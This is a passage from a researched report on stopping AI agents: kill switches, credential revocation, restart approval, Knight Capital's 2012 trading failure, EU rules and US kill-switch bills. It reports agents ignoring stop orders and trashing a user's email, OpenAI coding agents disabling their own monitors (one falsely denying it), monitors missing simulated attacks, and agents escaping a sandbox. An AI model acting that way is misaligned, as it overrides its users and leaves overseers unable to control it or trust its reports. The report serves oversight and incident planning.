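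Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the program around the model replaces the older part with a summary. Yue believes her instruction to wait disappeared at this point, which would explain why the same instruction had worked on a small inbox. Gizmodo reports that the agent later acknowledged remembering the instruction and violating it. That seems to contradict Yue, but the agent's reply is weak evidence, for the same reason as the PocketOS agent's confession. The agent may have picked up the rule again from her complaints.

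Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then told it to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to HackerNoon, it put hundreds of emails in the trash before Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so she may have been able to recover them.

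Yue's messages could stop the agent only if the program passed them to the model and the model obeyed. Some programs hold new messages until the current run ends, and the screenshots don't show whether OpenClaw did this or the model read her messages and carried on. Killing the process did not depend on the model's response, because it ended the program that was running the commands. Her earlier instruction to ask first, like her orders to stop, was only text in the conversation, and the commands for trashing mail worked with or without it. An approval gate on those commands would have remained in place after compaction.

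Hemingway (2026), in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, recommends keeping stop controls outside the agent's reasoning. Yue had such a control but had to be in the same building to use it. A company whose agents run in a data centre needs one that works remotely.

### What a stop has to reach

If the safety officer at the online shop kills the repair agent's process, Kubernetes or similar software may automatically start a replacement. To keep the agent stopped, the officer has to set that software to run no copies of it.

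The agent's credentials can also stay valid after its process ends. Okta, which sells identity and access management software, describes a "kill switch" for AI agents in which an administrator manually disables three things: the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that authorises it. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but any it already holds stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. If the shop's tokens last an hour, a script the agent started could keep changing the database for most of that hour. A team can avoid this by putting the three steps and the revocation into one command and testing it beforehand.

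Okta's kill switch does not yet trigger automatically when an agent misbehaves, though Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the staff who receive them. Disabling an agent in Okta also would not cancel a stray credential issued by another company. At PocketOS, for example, only Railway could have cancelled the token the Cursor agent found.

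Copies and sub-agents are harder to find. An agent may start other agents to handle parts of a job, and stopping the parent may not stop them. As OpenAI's shutdown in July showed, a team needs a complete list of what is running. The list should include sub-agents, and the system that starts them should keep it.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks an agent's traffic at the model proxies, the programs through which agents reach their models. MuleSoft says the block covers every proxy and that neighbouring agents will also reject the agent's requests. Without a model, the agent cannot produce its next command, but a script already running on a server can keep running.

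The operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a tenant (a customer's whole account). Limiting the stop this way lets other agents keep working, but the operator has to judge how far the problem extends. If a line planted in the shop's log misled one agent, the operator may also need to stop every other agent that read the log.

MuleSoft claims that stopping an agent by mistake causes only a few seconds of downtime. In Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the company also claims that its stop order stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it. MuleSoft's announcement gives no measurements to support either claim.

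A stop cannot undo an action that has already finished. OpenAI offers its business customers a monitor that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can block a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor reviews work as it happens, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor flags it. An alert that marks a request as "paused" confirms only that OpenAI has registered a block. The customer's own program runs the commands and may still be executing them. OpenAI tells customers to have that program send no further actions once it receives the error that reports the block.

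Whether the monitor can stop a conversation depends on how the customer connects to the model. OpenAI can stop one automatically if the connection lets it recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. For some other connections, OpenAI only sends alerts, and its Chat Completions interface has no such monitoring. A customer who sets up alerts could wrongly assume that OpenAI will also stop conversations automatically.

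A halt should immediately cancel any approvals the gateway still holds, rather than leave them to expire, along with any jobs the agent has scheduled for later. Otherwise, if an engineer approved a restart two minutes before the halt, the gateway may still carry it out after the agent has stopped. The gateway should also check for a halt immediately before it runs each action.

### Stopping halfway, and stopping only the writes

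Suppose the shop's agent decides to move the orders database to a larger disk. It closes the checkout so that no orders arrive during the move, copies the database, points the checkout at the copy and reopens it. If the officer halts the agent during the copying, the data is safe but the shop stays closed, which costs $1,000 a minute on the earlier figures. If the officer halts it just after the checkout reopens, new orders are already going into the copy. An engineer who assumes the move failed and switches back to the old disk would leave those orders out of the live database.

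Other services may also depend on the agent. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt everyday operations and that organisations need a plan for one. The shop's plan could name the person who reopens the checkout and give the location of the record of completed steps. The agent's program should write that record as the agent works, since the agent may not be available later to explain what it was doing.

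A gentler stop lets the agent finish its current step and then pauses it. Hemingway (2026) tested this kind of pause in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, along with three other controls: a hard stop with a limit on how many times the agent can loop, a ceiling on spending, and a breaker that detects repeated patterns. These limits can take effect before a person notices trouble. But deleting mail costs little, and one command can trash many messages, so Yue's agent could have done a lot of damage before it reached a limit on spending or loops.

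A team can also take away an agent's ability to make changes while letting it keep working.

| Type of stop | What changes | What the agent can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | The process ends and administrators revoke its credentials | Nothing | A change may be left half finished |
| Freeze on writes | The gateway refuses all write actions | Read, diagnose and propose repairs | An action that bypasses the gateway still runs |
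| Return to read-only access | Administrators replace the agent's credentials with ones that cannot write | Read, diagnose and propose repairs | Old tokens may still work until someone revokes them |

A freeze is the quickest to apply and lift, and it can cover every agent at once while the commander works out which one is causing trouble. The team can also exempt a single action, such as reopening the checkout. Read-only access takes longer to set up but gives better protection, because the database will reject writes even if the agent bypasses the gateway. It would have suited Yue, since OpenClaw could then have listed what it had trashed.

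Both partial stops leave the agent able to read, which is dangerous if an attacker controls it or it is copying private data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did much of their harm by reading passwords and files. In these cases the officer should order a full stop and accept the risk of a half-finished change.

### Why a restart needs its own approval

Restarting an agent lets it change live systems again, and whatever made it dangerous may still be there. MuleSoft advertises a single Restore command that returns an agent to the exact state it had before the freeze. This is convenient after a false alarm, but if planted text misled the agent, the restored state could still include that text. If Yue's diagnosis was right, resuming OpenClaw exactly where it left off would not have restored her instruction to wait.

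Restoring the agent also does not undo the changes it made. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, points out that the agent's records, transactions and effects on later work all remain. OpenAI advises customers not to retry a blocked workflow automatically, and says the person responsible should first compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes it made. OpenAI provides no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has stopped. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, does not consider a system recovered if it was brought back online before its behavior was validated.

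It makes sense to let one person halt an agent but require a second to approve its restart, because a mistaken halt usually loses some minutes of work, while a mistaken restart can repeat the original harm. The second person should not be running the repair. Before agreeing, they should know why the agent misbehaved, what state it left the systems in, and that no previously approved actions are waiting to run. The agent can then restart with new, read-only credentials and regain write access once its proposals look sound. This process can be quick during an outage, because engineers can continue the repair by hand.

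OpenAI restarted one paused model in stages, according to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. It first tested new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved, then restored limited access. The safeguards caught significantly more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated the remaining failures as low severity, including an attempted command that could have ended several processes. OpenAI saw no major safeguard failures in the several weeks after the restart. Replaying old failures is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't test for new kinds of misbehaviour.

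### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

A stop is also unreliable if the agent can alter the controls that would trigger it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported two cases from early October involving agents doing routine programming at OpenAI. Both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring safeguards, then interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI said the behaviour could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

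Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI did not give either case the severity rating that pages its security team immediately, so its 30-minute rule for pausing work would not have applied. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. Zorz writes that in those cases the company was still monitoring the original agent but not the software it had launched.

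OpenAI has since given Auto-review specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so this fix still relies on a model recognising what another model is doing. As a stronger measure, OpenAI plans to require a safety case (a documented argument that monitoring is adequate) for every category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that falls short.

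An agent should have no write access to the controls that would halt it, including the monitor's settings and alert delivery, the agent's own permissions and the stop switch. This rule works whether an agent misunderstands an instruction or is trying to avoid oversight, so a company can adopt it before anyone has explained the October cases.

The rule is harder to follow when engineers use agents to maintain the monitoring code itself. The agent can propose a change, but a person should approve it, and the agent's credentials should not allow it to put the change into effect. The system that launches programs can refuse to start one without a monitor, whatever the program's code contains. It can also stop an agent whose monitor goes silent. Hemingway recommends that stop controls fail closed. Both measures would apply that idea to monitoring, but they would also halt some harmless work whenever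 a monitor breaks down.

A protected monitor can still miss attacks. Axios describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring, reported with the company's older Claude Opus 4.6 model, that ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Those 20 would not have triggered an automatic stop that depended on the monitoring. According to Axios, researchers also don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

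### How many organisations have tested a stop

MuleSoft advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent outside production before they have to halt one for real. In a thorough drill, the shop's staff would give a test agent a sub-agent, a valid token and an approved write waiting in the queue. They would then halt the agent and check whether the sub-agent kept running, the token still worked or the write went through.

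Few organisations seem to run drills. The most direct evidence is a poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, of more than 3,400 such professionals. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. According to ISACA's preview of the results, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within an hour.

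In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 39% of respondents did not know whether a documented process existed, so some may have worked at organisations with a tested process they had never heard of. Excluding that 39% raises the 12% to about 20%. The question also covered AI systems in general, so the results are only a rough guide to agents that change live systems.

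Senior leaders sound more confident. The consultancy EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 of them in business and government, and 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026) reported that the share was less than half among chief executives. These answers are beliefs about what would happen, and Yue probably also believed she could stop her agent before it reached her real inbox.

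Automatic stops are rarer. In a Salt Security survey with more than 380 responses, 17.5% said their organisations could automatically interrupt an agent that behaved unexpectedly in production, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). This is compatible with EY's 65%, which would include organisations where a person has to stop the agent manually.

Other surveys asked about recovery after an agent has done harm. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports that 30% of 804 decision-makers had robust, fully tested ways to roll back an agent's actions, while 43% said their recovery processes did not cover all agents or types of incident. A survey of more than 300 IT decision-makers by the backup company Keepit, described in Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), found that 94% were confident their recovery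 plans covered agents but only 32% tested those plans monthly. Monthly testing is a demanding standard that a company testing every quarter would miss. Both Keepit and Rubrik, the company that supported the Economist Enterprise study, sell recovery services, so they gain if customers feel unprepared.

Faye describes a smaller study by theCUBE Research of 25 technology and security leaders. Nineteen had agents in production, and none of those 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. Only four of the 25 had tested their response to an incident involving AI or an agent.

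## Stop controls required by law: Knight Capital, European trading rules and AI bills

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. A US rule already required brokers to control their automated trading. European regulators later wrote a more specific stop control into law, and legislators are now considering similar requirements for AI.

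### How Knight lost control of its orders

The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges for each large "parent" order until it had bought or sold the full amount. In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

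Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked, and nobody noticed the defect this caused.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the function that should have stopped it no longer worked.

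Knight's SMARS system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

### Who could have stopped the trading

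From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the eighth server and install the missing code. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. On average, the firm was adding about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so an automatic block at the limit could have acted almost at once. Knight's main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not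 quickly tell where the new ones came from.

The SEC does not identify anyone at Knight with the authority to disconnect SMARS, or the person who finally stopped the orders. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, who searched for the cause while the router kept trading. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to stop searching and disconnect the router. The team may also have been reluctant to interrupt legitimate customers' orders, since SMARS handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, but the SEC does not discuss their reasons.

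In trying to fix the problem, the team made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so flagged orders now activated it there too. A reviewer asked to approve the reversal could easily have thought it safe, since reversing the latest change is often sensible. GitLab lets its engineers reverse some changes without asking. If the team had disconnected SMARS first, their mistaken diagnosis would have done no further damage.

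### What the market access rule required

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule treats brokers as gatekeepers because their customers' orders reach exchanges through them. A broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, duplicate orders, and orders with an implausible price or size. It must review those controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

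Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, its order router, but did not adequately check the orders SMARS sent out. The SEC suggested comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it, which would have exposed that the router was sending thousands of orders for each one it received. Railway had a similar gap in the PocketOS case, where its dashboard had a protection that its API lacked. Both companies needed the control at the last point before the action took effect.

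The market access rule, as the SEC describes it, does not specifically require a kill switch. The SEC relied on the broader duty to manage the risks of market access in finding that Knight needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also found that a simple second check of the software installation could have prevented the incident.

Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. Staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others needed similar protection. A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent's stop button by checking that it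 works without deciding when staff should press it.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Its trading loss was 38 times as large, so the threat of a bigger fine would probably have given it little more reason to take care. The settlement's independent review of Knight's order routers, capital limits and incident response may have been more useful than the fine.

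### Europe's kill function

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific. It requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets them cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. The European Commission adopted the regulation in 2016, and it has applied since 3 January 2018. Britain kept a version after leaving the EU.

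The kill function alone would not have saved Knight, because cancelling an order does not reverse a completed trade and SMARS would have kept sending new orders. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market. It also requires a throttle, which counts how often a trading strategy has run and disables the system after a preset number of repeats, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. A throttle on SMARS could have stopped Power Peg early, depending on the limit Knight set.

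Throttles work well against trading errors that cause damage through repetition, but they would be less useful against a single destructive command like the one at PocketOS.

The regulation also requires a firm's compliance staff, who check that it obeys the rules, either to have direct access to the kill function or to be able at all times to contact someone who has it. Contact is weaker than direct access because the regulation does not require the person they reach to do as they ask. It does require compliance and risk staff to have enough authority to challenge traders when trading becomes disorderly. A firm must also have a written policy on using the kill function, and that policy could specify whose decision prevails.

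The trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who do not report to that trader must both watch the trading as it happens. That reporting line makes the risk staff more independent than FEMA's safety officer. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. Before a firm sends an order that its own controls have blocked, the risk staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. Each approval may cover only a specific trade, so a trader cannot use it to switch off the control for the day.

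Firms must test these controls every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This test might have revealed that Knight's monitoring screen fell behind under load. The validation report goes to the firm's internal auditors and senior managers, and the regulation does not require the firm to publish it. The regulation therefore sets out what firms must be able to do but provides no evidence of how quickly staff have used a kill function in a real failure.

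### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a broader rule on human oversight. It covers AI systems classified as high-risk, either because they serve a listed purpose such as biometric identification or because they are connected with certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure.

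Article 14 requires the stop to bring the system to "a halt in a safe state". This matters for work with several steps, such as the shop agent's database move, where a badly timed halt would leave the checkout closed. A stop that meets this requirement might finish or reverse the current step before halting the system.

Article 14 also requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not help much, since Anthropic's testers knew they were under assessment yet approved most of the dangerous commands. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes, which would be a better test of whether the oversight works.

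The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. If two people each rejected half of all wrong matches and their errors were independent, together they would reject 75%. If each rejected only 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, together they would reject about 25%. Both combined percentages would be lower if the two people tended to miss the same errors.

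Two exceptions weaken the rule. EU or national law can waive the second confirmation as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The Act's recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, so the check provides a second opinion but not a full separation of duties.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers authority as well as training. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, argues that authority is the element most often missing, and that an overseer does not really have it if a manager reviews every override as an exception. The same could be true of a safety officer who has to justify each halt to the person running the repair.

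None of this is legally binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it does not.

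Many repair agents will probably remain outside Article 14. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component. The 2026 amendment limits that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and excludes those intended solely for purposes such as automation or service efficiency. An agent that restarts the shop's checkout seems to be excluded.

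### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no comparable federal law on stopping AI systems. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House. The bill would apply to a company that offers others an AI system developed using more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year.

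Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These milder measures resemble the partial stops available for a single agent, but would apply to every customer of a model at once.

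DHS could order a company to use these controls after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event would qualify:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
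- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. On a literal reading, a covered system that altered its own safety restrictions without permission could trigger an order before it had damaged anything. This would let DHS act early, but it would also give officials broad discretion. The bill limits that discretion by requiring a response proportionate to the incident.

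A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill does not specify what a company would have to show before DHS lifted a shutdown, or who would test the model before it returned to use.

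The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so DHS might argue that the agents left the test when they attacked another company's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and its definition of a covered product may not include an unreleased model. The bill's emergency power might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which happened before the bill was introduced.

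At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. Otherwise, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Support and criticism

Lieu mainly argues that AI systems now carry out transactions and control equipment, so a failure can do more than produce a bad answer. He wants the government to have clear authority to stop these systems. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Moran similarly argues that people should keep the ability to control the technology they build while allowing it to advance.

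Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes another supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. His group's polling found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. That suggests the public is receptive, but general support for AI safety does not show whether voters want DHS to hold a shutdown power.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would rather require monitoring. He told NBC that AI systems had not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". In the July incident, agents did take over machines outside their sandbox, which undermines the first half of that statement. But the incident partly supports his preference for monitoring. OpenAI was able to shut its agents down once it decided to, but it had not been running the monitors that might have led it to decide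 sooner.

Other critics worry about the government's power. WCBM's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (2026), a radio station's repost of a Townhall opinion piece, warns in its headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, given the required finding, the consultation and the right to go to court. But the criticism has some merit because the definition of loss of control is broad, especially since an appeal would not suspend the order.

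TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the risk to businesses that depend on a model. An order under the bill aimed at one dangerous use could also interrupt hospitals, banks and repair agents that were not involved in it. The bill would require DHS to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and companies would have to notify users of an order where practicable. Customers would still need their own plan for working without the model.

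Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would instead leave the decision to shut down a model to the company that developed it, but would require advanced models sold in the United States to include a shutdown mechanism (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*, based on an Anadolu Agency story). In September, Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but the Senate blocked it. A single senator can block such a request, so the outcome does not show how a majority would have voted.

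### Who should hold the power to stop

| Law or bill | Who could order a stop | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | The broker, mainly through automatic limits on orders | In force |
| European trading regulation | The firm, whose compliance staff must have access to the kill function or to someone who holds it | In force |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | The people assigned to oversee the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
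| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer or DHS | In a House committee |

A stop inside the firm is faster than a government order. Knight built up about $150 million of unwanted positions every minute, and European firms have five seconds to generate an alert. Under Lieu's bill, a company would have 15 days to report a covered incident to DHS. Officials might learn of a disaster sooner from the news, but they would still have to reach a finding and consult two other officials before issuing an order. An order could help with a danger that lasts for days, such as a model that its developer refuses to withdraw, but it would come too late to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds.

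The firm's engineers also usually know more than DHS, which would have to ask them which servers run a model and which customers depend on it. But Knight's engineers knew SMARS better than any regulator and still removed the wrong code. Knowledge of a system helps most with finding the fault. To decide whether to disconnect SMARS, Knight needed to know only that the system was buying and selling billions of dollars of shares that nobody had ordered.

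Independence is a reason to give the government the power to stop a system, although it would not have solved Knight's problem. Knight was losing its own money and had a strong reason to stop, but it lacked an automatic limit and a rule for disconnecting. AI developers may have weaker reasons to stop, because the harm can fall on somebody else, as it did on Hugging Face. Compliance staff with access to a kill function are more independent than the researchers running a test, but they still work for the company that wants the results.

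Government officials may face pressure to order a needless shutdown after a frightening news story, or to leave a model running because government agencies use it. A court can correct an unjustified order, but Lieu's bill gives outsiders no way to challenge DHS's decision not to issue one.

The European trading regulation is a possible model for combining the firm's speed with some of the government's independence. The firm operates the kill function, but regulators and exchanges must be able to reach its monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its emergency contacts outside trading hours. A similar rule for AI developers would have given officials someone to call at each large laboratory when Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July. OpenAI's test runs continued for three more days, and a question from a regulator might have led the company to check them sooner.
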